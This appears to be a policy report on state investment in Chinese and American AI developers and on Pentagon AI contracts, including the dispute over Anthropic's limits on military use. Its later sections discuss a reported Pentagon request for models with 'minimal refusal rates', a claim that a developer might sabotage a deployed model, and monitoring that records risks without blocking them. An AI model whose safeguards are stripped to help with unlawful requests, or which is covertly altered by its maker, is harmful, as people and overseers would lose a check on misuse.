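The new investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each investor's share of the partnership. The table shows the DeepSeek holdings, calculated from these shares, of the investors with clear links to the state.

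| State-linked investor | Share of the partnership | Share of DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| Fund linked to the insurer China Life | 4.78% | 0.83% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.50% |
| Two vehicles of the investment bank CICC | 1.91% | 0.33% |
| Fund linked to the chip maker SMIC | 1.60% | 0.28% |
| National AI fund | Owns its shares directly | 0.23% |
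| Total | 26.5% | about 4.8% |

The AI fund's stake has shrunk from 0.28 to 0.23 percent because DeepSeek issued new shares. The total of 4.8 percent is approximate. Several of these companies also have private shareholders, so the state's economic interest is smaller than that. But some of the private funds in the partnership may have raised part of their money from state investors.

China Mobile's share of the round was worth about 8 billion yuan, eight times what the national AI fund has invested. The state therefore owns its part of DeepSeek mainly through state-owned companies, although the fund has received more attention.

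Almost none of these shares come with a vote. Liang controls the partnership, and its investors are entitled only to their share of the returns. The AI fund bought its shares in DeepSeek directly, but its 0.23 percent stake is too small to decide a vote. IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* estimates that Liang still owns about 67 percent of the company.

DeepSeek could impose these terms because so many investors wanted to take part. According to Yang's sources, the company vetted its investors, told them little and refused to negotiate. At least one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from joining such a partnership. First-round investors also had to agree not to sell for five years. The state investors that took part accepted DeepSeek's conditions, although guidance funds typically set the conditions when they invest in a start-up.

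The high demand also suggests that DeepSeek did not need the state's money. It originally wanted 50 billion yuan in the second round and turned some private investors away. State-linked investors supplied about 28 billion yuan, much of which private investors could probably have replaced. Without the state's money, DeepSeek might have raised somewhat less but would still have passed its original target.

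The state investors may value their business relationship with DeepSeek more than their shares in it. China Mobile and China Telecom both sell cloud computing, and a popular model attracts customers. The government also does not need shareholder votes to influence DeepSeek, because Chinese regulators can already block the release of a public chatbot.

### Moonshot and Zhipu

Moonshot has taken state money in several steps. China Mobile joined a $2 billion funding round in May 2026, according to *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation*. In July, company records showed a new shareholder linked to the national social security fund, according to 鞭牛士's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026).

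Later that month Moonshot raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion. 민 (2026), in *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다*, reports that the national AI fund was a major investor, and 战投观察 reports that it led the round. The size of its stake is not public. The whole round was about 10 percent of the company, so the fund must have bought less than that, but it could easily own a larger share of Moonshot than of DeepSeek.

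In March 2025 Reuters reported that Zhipu, a developer that grew out of Tsinghua University, had raised state money three times within a month: more than 1 billion yuan from a group that included Hangzhou city funds, 500 million from a state-owned company in Zhuhai, and 300 million from Chengdu. The Hangzhou investment was partly meant to help Zhipu serve businesses in the surrounding province, a typical aim for a local fund.

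The state's combined stake in Zhipu is hard to establish because many local investors bought shares at different times. Zhipu is now listed and was worth about $56 billion in May, so these investors can eventually sell their shares at a profit and put the money into other companies.

The AI fund and the state telephone companies invested in DeepSeek and Moonshot only after both had become famous. Their money did not pay for the models that made those companies successful, though it may help pay for the next ones. Zhipu is the best example of a developer that received substantial state investment while still struggling to raise enough money elsewhere.

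### Whether state funds choose good companies

Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman compared government and private venture funds in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024). They had three main findings:

- Government funds spread their investments more widely across China, while private funds concentrated on a few large cities.
- Government funds chose companies that looked weaker at the time of investment, but those companies later grew faster than the ones private funds chose.
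- Private funds tended to follow government funds into the same companies, especially when a company had looked weak and the government of its home town had invested.

One explanation is that local officials know about promising companies that investors in Beijing and Shanghai have never heard of, and that private funds take a government investment as a sign that a company is worth considering. If so, public money brings in private money that would not have come otherwise, which is the purpose of a guidance fund.

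Other explanations are possible. A city that owns part of a company may also help it grow by giving it contracts, cheap office space or permits. Private investors may follow because they expect such favours, whatever they think of the technology. Small, weak companies can also grow quickly in percentage terms because they start from so little.

The study also covers many kinds of AI companies, few of which ever tried to train a frontier model. DeepSeek and Moonshot had private money before state money, the reverse of the study's pattern. Moonshot's early backers included Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm HongShan, and state investors came later. Government funds did not discover most of China's leading model developers, though they may be good at finding overlooked companies in smaller cities.

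### The debate over an AI bubble

Some Chinese investors compare their AI market to a children's game in which players pass a flower while someone beats a drum, and whoever holds the flower when the drum stops loses. An investor who buys overpriced shares can still make money if someone else will pay more for them. Critics point out that valuations have risen faster than revenue, that many companies have no clear way to profit, and that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in two years.

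The number of closures is less alarming than it looks. China's industry ministry counted only about 6,000 AI companies in 2025, so most of the 80,000 must have been very small or merely listed AI among their activities. Most start-ups also normally fail. The figure shows that many people tried to enter the industry, but it does not measure how much public money they lost.

Valuations are better evidence of a bubble. Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek's annualised revenue at $1 billion, so its $92 billion valuation is about 90 times its revenue and depends on very rapid growth. Moonshot's July valuation was about 35 times its revenue, using Epoch AI's estimate for September. OpenAI, in which guidance funds have no part, is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which is also about 35 times its revenue, so if there is a bubble, Chinese industrial policy cannot be its only cause.

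Wang thinks much of the apparent bubble is the policy working as intended. China supported solar panels and electric cars in a similar way. Public money drew far too many companies into each industry, most of them failed or merged, and the survivors became some of the strongest in the world. On this view, the government does not need to predict which companies will succeed, because it can fund many and let competition eliminate the weaker ones.

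Suppose a state fund invests 100 million yuan in each of ten companies and nine of them fail. The fund loses 900 million yuan, but the policy may still be worthwhile if the tenth company is valuable enough, or if it later hired engineers trained at the failed companies. A private venture fund also counts on a few successes to make up for many losses, but the state can accept a lower financial return because it also wants benefits for the rest of the economy.

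Companies with state investment must still be allowed to fail if they cannot compete. A city that owns shares in a weak company has reasons to keep it alive with contracts and new loans, which ties up engineers and chips that a better company could use. Buy-back clauses that require founders to repay investors after an honest failure will lead talented people to take fewer risks, and may leave those who fail unable to try again.

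Too many companies entering frontier AI can slow the best developer, unless the weaker ones give up early and release their chips. Frontier training depends on concentrating chips, so if ten companies each have a tenth of China's supply, none may reach the frontier. In solar manufacturing, by contrast, even excess factories helped lower prices for everyone, because manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they produced more.

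Wang's argument is more convincing for robots, specialised chips and software that uses existing models, where a small company can test an idea cheaply and a country benefits from having many such companies. For frontier models, the case for spreading money widely is weak as long as China is short of chips.

### American stakes in chip and quantum companies

The US government now owns stakes in 41 companies, according to an analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Many of the companies mine or process minerals. By February 2026 the government had committed about $10 billion, most of it to the chip maker Intel.

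In August 2025 President Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his past ties to China. Days later, Trump announced that Intel would give the government about 10 percent of its shares in return for $8.9 billion from the Commerce Department. All of the money came from existing support, with $5.7 billion from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for making military chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026).

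The deal gave taxpayers shares in return for their money, so they will profit if Intel does well. Intel's other shareholders now own a smaller part of the company. Intel had already won the same sum in grants, so the deal gave it little extra money to build factories. Any effect on frontier AI will be slow and indirect, because Intel makes few of the chips that developers use to train their models.

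In 2026 the government also agreed to take a stake of roughly 2 percent in the chip maker GlobalFoundries. In May the administration said it would take stakes totalling $2 billion in nine quantum-computing companies, according to Reuters. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines, but AI developers do not use them to train frontier models.

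Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, objects that the government is supposed to be neutral between companies but now owns shares in some of them. It could favour those companies when it awards contracts or writes rules. He also points out that Congress never approved the programme. In the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, Congress passed a law before the government bought shares in banks.

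Supporters of government shareholdings can reply that a company that receives public money should share its profits with the public. That is a reasonable argument for taking shares in exchange for a grant, but it does not resolve the objection about neutrality. Resolving it would require rules that separate the officials who manage the shares from those who regulate the companies or buy from them.

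### The proposal for a stake in OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested to Trump in 2025 that the government should own part of the leading AI companies. According to Reuters, the news outlet NOTUS reported in June 2026 that officials had held early talks with developers. The companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and the government would use the returns for the public, perhaps as a payment to every household. In July the *Financial Times* reported that the discussions concerned a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, and that Altman wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to make similar arrangements, according to The Brussels Times.

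Trump's cabinet disagreed about what to do with the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, which would invest for the whole country, according to Semafor. Altman had imagined a mix of Trump Accounts and the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend.

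At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, a 5 percent stake would be worth $70 billion. If the government sold the whole stake at once and divided the money among about 130 million American households, each would receive roughly $540. If it kept the shares and they paid out 4 percent a year, each household would receive about $22 a year. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, doubts there would be any payments for a long time, because AI companies spend what they earn on growth.

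The idea has found few supporters outside OpenAI:

- Executives at Microsoft and Meta responded coldly.
- Anthropic was not discussing a stake with the administration.
- Two Republican senators criticised the proposal. Cynthia Lummis called it a "head-scratcher", and John Kennedy said he did not trust the heads of the AI companies.
- Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, was sceptical.
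- Caleb Max, who leads an AI industry association, said companies needed clear federal laws more than they needed government money.

A gift of shares to the government would have no direct effect on the pace of AI, because OpenAI would receive no cash for them. The indirect effects could be larger. Investors might see a government stake as a sign that Washington would rescue OpenAI in a crisis, and so lend to it at lower interest rates. Regulators might hesitate to impose a rule that would reduce the value of the public's shares.

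Owning shares in one AI developer could give the government a conflict of interest when it regulates that developer's competitors. In June 2026 the administration restricted foreign use of Anthropic's newest models, which forced the company to pause their release. If the government had owned 5 percent of OpenAI at the time, it would have held shares in the competitor most likely to gain. Anthropic would have had reason to doubt officials' motives, even if they had acted purely for security reasons. Requiring the same percentage from every major developer, as Altman suggests, would reduce this problem but would be much harder to negotiate.

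The US government had not announced a stake in any leading AI developer by early December 2026. Trump told *TIME* "I might" when asked whether the government might invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI has delayed its stock market listing and expects to be ready in 2027, its president, Greg Brockman, said in Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). After a listing, a gift of shares to the government would affect many more owners, who could object or sue.

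Trump has also considered a stake in Nvidia. He said on 23 November that he would have "loved" one but did not want to be sued. A stake would be especially awkward because the government decides which Nvidia chips China may buy, and each sale it approved would raise the value of its shares. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the stakes the government already has.

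## Pentagon contracts with AI developers

The US government can influence an AI developer as a customer, without owning shares in it. Since 2025 the Pentagon has made agreements with most of the leading American developers. The sums are small for companies of their size, but the Pentagon also decides which suppliers may work on classified networks, and on what terms. In 2026 it excluded Anthropic, which had insisted on two limits on the military use of its models.

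### How the Pentagon buys a model

An ordinary defence contract follows detailed rules on competition, accounting and disputes. For AI, officials often use an "other transaction" agreement instead, which is exempt from most of those rules. NASA first used such agreements in the 1950s. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) describes the usual steps:

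1. Officials describe a problem, and companies propose solutions in short papers, slides or video demonstrations.
2. Officials choose one or more companies and negotiate the terms, including who owns the resulting data and inventions.
3. The companies build prototypes.
4. If a prototype works, the Pentagon can order it on a larger scale without holding a new competition.

In the defence authorisation act for 2016, Congress allowed the Pentagon to follow a successful prototype with a full contract without holding a new competition. Until then, a small company could build a successful prototype and run out of money while it waited for a full contract. The Pentagon made about 1,700 awards under these "other transaction" agreements in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the agreements the preferred way to buy software.

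The agreements are also harder for outsiders to check. USAspending, the public database of federal contracts, does not show them, and the Pentagon's yearly list for Congress is not public. Congress's audit office found in September 2025 that the Pentagon still lacked good data on them. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama, encouraged their use in some cases but warned of corruption and of badly written agreements that make it hard to hold a company to its promises.

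Contract announcements usually give the ceiling, which is the most the government may pay. Obligated funds, the money it has legally committed, can be much lower. For example, under an agreement with a $200 million ceiling, the Pentagon might commit $20 million for a first prototype and $30 million for a second, then stop. The developer would receive $50 million.

Developers also sell to the armed forces through other companies. A cloud provider or a defence contractor such as Palantir puts the model on its own platform, charges the military and pays the developer. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, in this way since March 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Part of a developer's military revenue can therefore come from contracts in another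 company's name.

A supplier also needs security approval. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the government's purchasing agency separately approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified cloud work. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new Claude model before the armed forces may use it in operations. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of their public release will be hard to meet unless this testing becomes much faster.

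### The July 2025 agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies were to develop AI agents for combat, intelligence and office work. The Pentagon did not name specific missions.

More detail emerged in September 2026, after a news outlet sued for the records. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. All four companies agreed to provide their best models and to brief officials on how those models perform and what future ones may do. In return, the Pentagon could give them test datasets for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.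 The companies' engineers and policy staff also take part in simulated crises with military staff.

One stated aim of the contracts is the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A developer that sees where its model fails on a military test can train the next version to do better, so the contracts may affect what developers build even if the payments are small.

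The four companies also promised to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better. The Pentagon still has a reason to ask the companies, because nobody else knows much about models in development, but it could also pay someone independent to check the forecasts.

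Later amendments added more work, but the government redacted the details. One amendment, dated 27 February 2026, covers OpenAI's models on classified networks and allows the company to place engineers with military units, including the combatant commands that run operations abroad. A section called "System Oversight" is fully redacted. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government has not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

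### The May 2026 deals

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". It did not disclose the sums. Some companies already had contracts, while others had only agreed to sign one later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*.

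Of the eight companies, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) develop frontier models, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide cloud computing to run such models. Nvidia's deal covers its Nemotron models but not its chips. Reflection AI is much younger than the others. One of its investors is 1789 Capital, where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists treats the deal as a possible conflict of interest.

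The conditions in the agreements varied by company. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said at the time that guardrails were negotiable with every company. Nvidia's agreement mentions civil liberties and constitutional rights, according to a person familiar with it. Another company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). Without the full texts, outsiders cannot tell whether these clauses go beyond existing law.

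### Counting the Pentagon's AI spending

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), published in May by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gives the most quoted count of federal AI contracts. It covers contracts in a commercial collection whose descriptions contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI". From September 2023 to March 2026 there were 1,743 such contracts, with $7.2 billion obligated and a potential value of $91.8 billion. The Pentagon accounted for 98.9 percent of the potential value but only 76 percent of the contracts.

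The government had committed about 8% of the potential value. Much of that value is in contracts that price each order separately, so agencies may never spend most of it.

A keyword search can undercount or overcount AI contracts. It misses a contract for drone software that mentions only "autonomy" or "machine learning", but counts the whole of a large computing contract that mentions AI once. It may also miss many "other transaction" agreements, including those with frontier developers, if the data it searches has the same gap as USAspending.

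Denford and colleagues also report that obligated funds had grown more than tenfold since their previous count in 2024. That growth rate is unreliable because the earlier count covered 20 months and the new one about 30. They list 657 Pentagon contracts in 2024, but their 2024 dataset contains only 489 from all agencies, so some of the older figures seem to be running totals. The older dollar amounts look plausible, since the researchers found $675 million obligated by 2024 and Fortune (2024) counted about $670 million in Pentagon AI contracts with nearly 323 companies in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

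The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists added up the money set aside for defence work by nine AI companies that had recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that did. The total for the last fiscal year was more than $5.8 billion, or about 0.6 percent of a Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion. It covers all the companies' defence work, so it can include ordinary cloud storage and data software.

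The latest budget request does not give a clear total either. Its largest item for AI computing is $46 billion, which is still unapproved and would mostly buy chips and data centres, with little for developers' models. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, finds few safeguards to ensure that the costs of military AI are properly counted. Any single figure for Pentagon spending on frontier models is therefore a guess, but the known agreements suggest hundreds of millions of dollars a year rather than tens of billions.

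### What an agreement is worth to a developer

The July 2025 agreement with Anthropic ran for two years, so its $200 million ceiling averaged at most $100 million a year. Based on Epoch AI's revenue estimates for September 2026, $100 million is about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue and 0.25 percent of OpenAI's. In August 2025, a month after the agreement, Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $5 billion, so $100 million was then about 2 percent of it.

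Investors can supply far more money than Pentagon contracts. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement, and the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic's models at the time. Direct military revenue is too small to change how fast either company can train new models.

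Besides revenue, the agreements give a developer access to classified networks, where it faces few competitors because others must first pass the same vetting. The developer also gets test data and expert users that it could not find elsewhere. A model that handles intelligence reports well may be better at other work involving long, contradictory documents, although there is no public measurement of this benefit.

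Military approval also influences other customers. Defence contractors can build products around a model that the Pentagon accepts, and a bank may see a Top Secret clearance as evidence that a supplier takes security seriously. When Anthropic lost the government's approval, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the California district court that the government's measures together could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. This is the company's own estimate, but even $2 billion would be ten times the agreement's $200 million ceiling.

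Political protection is harder to measure. Officials have a reason to protect a company whose models the armed forces use every day, and such a company can describe a proposed regulation as a threat to national security. The nine companies that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists studied raised their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, which suggests they value the connection. But the protection has limits, as the government turned against Anthropic even though Claude was already deeply embedded in military systems.

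Defence work can also make it harder to keep staff. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began, nearly 1,000 Google employees and about a hundred from OpenAI signed a letter asking their employers to refuse the same demands. After employees protested in 2018, Google had declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, but this time it signed a deal with the Pentagon.

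### The terms that Anthropic refused

Anthropic's policy for military customers was looser than its policy for the public. By January 2026 it allowed uses such as analyzing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations. It had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those two.

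Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept Anthropic's limits on these uses.

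The Pentagon held that an elected government should decide how to use a weapon or tool within the law. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over his department. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in a December meeting that officials call the company in real time whenever they needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander could not rely on such an arrangement in the middle of an operation.

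A real military operation had added to the mistrust. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in it. Media reports that Anthropic put into the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the government has not identified any attempt to stop it.

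### The supply-chain risk designation

At the end of the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. The government normally uses that label for companies with links to foreign adversaries. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to obtain Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security.

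Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly completed its agreement for classified networks the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed".

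Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach an agreement.

### The two lawsuits

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each law has its own route for appeals. The courts reached opposite results.

| | California case | Washington case |
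| --- | --- | --- |
| Law the Pentagon used | A 2010 provision on military computer systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September) |
| Position in late November | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation is in force, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

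In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before it was punished. The Pentagon had said in its risk assessment that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But Anthropic showed that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

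The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered a law with a broader definition. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating how the model functions, even if it has "noble intentions". As evidence of the risk, the majority cited research questions that Claude had refused to answer at a federal agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also found that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that this law also requires a malicious purpose.

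On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive branch since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

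For defence contractors, the ruling that upheld the designation matters more. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the order against Anthropic as an active requirement. However, the ban is narrower than the one Hegseth first announced. Government lawyers in the California case said the designation at issue there would not stop contractors from using Claude for civilian customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

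### Weighing the two sides' arguments

The Pentagon has a good case for refusing to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Soldiers need to know in advance whether a system will do what they ask, and people can disagree about what a term such as "mass surveillance" covers. If each supplier set its own limits, planners would have to remember which model they may use for which task.

The case for the designation is weaker, because it also restricts what other companies may use in their work for the Pentagon. The refusals that the appeals court cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. At a hearing in May, Katsas worried that a model might behave unpredictably, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That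 concern applies equally to the models the Pentagon bought instead.

Other parts of the government also kept working with Anthropic. In April the company's leaders met White House officials to discuss its flaw-finding model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Michael called Mythos a "separate national security moment" because of its unusual abilities. This continued work makes it harder to believe that officials feared sabotage, though a government could sensibly use a powerful tool from a company it distrusts.

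Officials have also described Anthropic's limits too broadly. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic forbids using its software for weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState reports that Anthropic had allowed weapons development.

Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because a private company's view of what surveillance law should say has no democratic authority. Another company might use the same freedom to impose limits that most voters would reject. Congress could settle the matter by writing rules for military AI that apply to every supplier. Until it does, the Pentagon and its suppliers will decide part of the policy in private each time they negotiate a contract.

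### The move to other suppliers

The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months. Michael told reporters that by 10 September it had moved roughly 90 percent of its classified AI work to other models and expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing battlefield data and identifying targets, had switched months earlier. Before that switch, US Central Command had reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban.

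Michael said users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but he gave no test results and had an incentive to present the change as a success. His stronger argument was that relying on a single model, whichever company made it, had been a mistake because the leading developer changes so often.

Some staff were less satisfied. One official told Vincent that work that would take four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which could not connect to an email inbox or let users build their own agents. A different model would not fix these faults because they are in the platform.

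The speed of the change shows that neither side had much leverage over the other. The Pentagon could find other frontier models because several American companies compete to make them, and Anthropic could refuse because most of its revenue came from other customers. A smaller developer with the same objections might have had to give in.

### Whether military customers change how models behave

A developer can limit what a model does in several ways. Contract terms prohibit certain uses, but the model does not enforce them. Separate software can monitor requests and block some of them. Training changes the model's tendency to refuse requests. A military customer might change one of these limits without affecting the others.

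Anthropic's two limits were contract terms. The California district court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Accepting "all lawful uses" would therefore have changed what officials were allowed to do with Claude, but not necessarily how it answered.

Claude Gov is better evidence that customers affect how AI models behave. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, while Claude Gov's monitoring software only records a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. The health agency's problem also arose because it was using the commercial version instead of the tailored one. Anthropic willingly changed its product for government customers well before the dispute.

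The Pentagon seems to have asked OpenAI for a version of its model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) quotes the phrase from a contract document that the government released. OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the final agreement does not contain it.

It is unclear whether the released document is the signed version. Biddle had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. A separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government agreed to a version of the same amendment on 6 February, but not whether that version included the disputed phrase. The request is good evidence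 of what the Pentagon wanted, but it does not show that OpenAI trained a model to meet it.

It would often be reasonable for a military model to refuse fewer requests than a public chatbot. A soldier who disposes of bombs, for example, needs to know how a bomb works, which a public chatbot may decline to explain. But training a model to refuse less could also make it help with an unlawful request. Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and a model that almost never refuses would remove one chance for someone to notice a problem.

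The appeals court's ruling gives developers another reason to reduce refusals. If training a model to decline a task can make its developer a supply-chain risk, a company that wants defence work will be careful about which refusals it keeps. Developers without a Pentagon contract also face this pressure, because a defence contractor may avoid any model that could later be banned.

OpenAI still says its agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These sound close to the limits Anthropic lost its contracts over. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's clauses because they only repeat what the law and Pentagon policy already require, so they take no decision away from officials. Or it may have objected more to Anthropic's public resistance than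 to the limits themselves, which is closer to what Judge Lin found.

OpenAI and Google had also loosened their policies on military use months before signing the largest agreements in July. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons in early 2025. The prospect of defence work may have encouraged both changes, but the contracts cannot have caused them directly.

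No public evidence shows that military customers have changed the models everyone else uses. Researchers could test for this by giving the same sensitive requests to a company's public models from before and after its defence agreements, though they would have to rule out the many other reasons developers adjust refusals. Public models are most likely to be affected if a developer decides that a separate military version costs too much to maintain and trains one model for both groups. A refusal removed for the Pentagon would then disappear for the public too.

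## Chinese military purchasing and military-civil fusion

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can use many of the country's best AI models without signing a contract with the developers, because the models are open-weight. The developers therefore have little chance to set conditions on military use the way Anthropic tried to with the Pentagon. The PLA mainly pays state-owned defence groups, universities and smaller technology companies to install models or build drones, sensors and software. Chinese leaders have tried for decades to widen this group of suppliers, most recently through the policy of military-civil fusion.

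### How military-civil fusion works

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, to help the economy and make the companies more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a main part of his defence policy, according to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). Xi wants civilian technology to reach the armed forces more easily and private firms to compete with the state-owned companies that have long dominated defence work. Officials have used the policy's name less often in recent years, but their aims have stayed the same.

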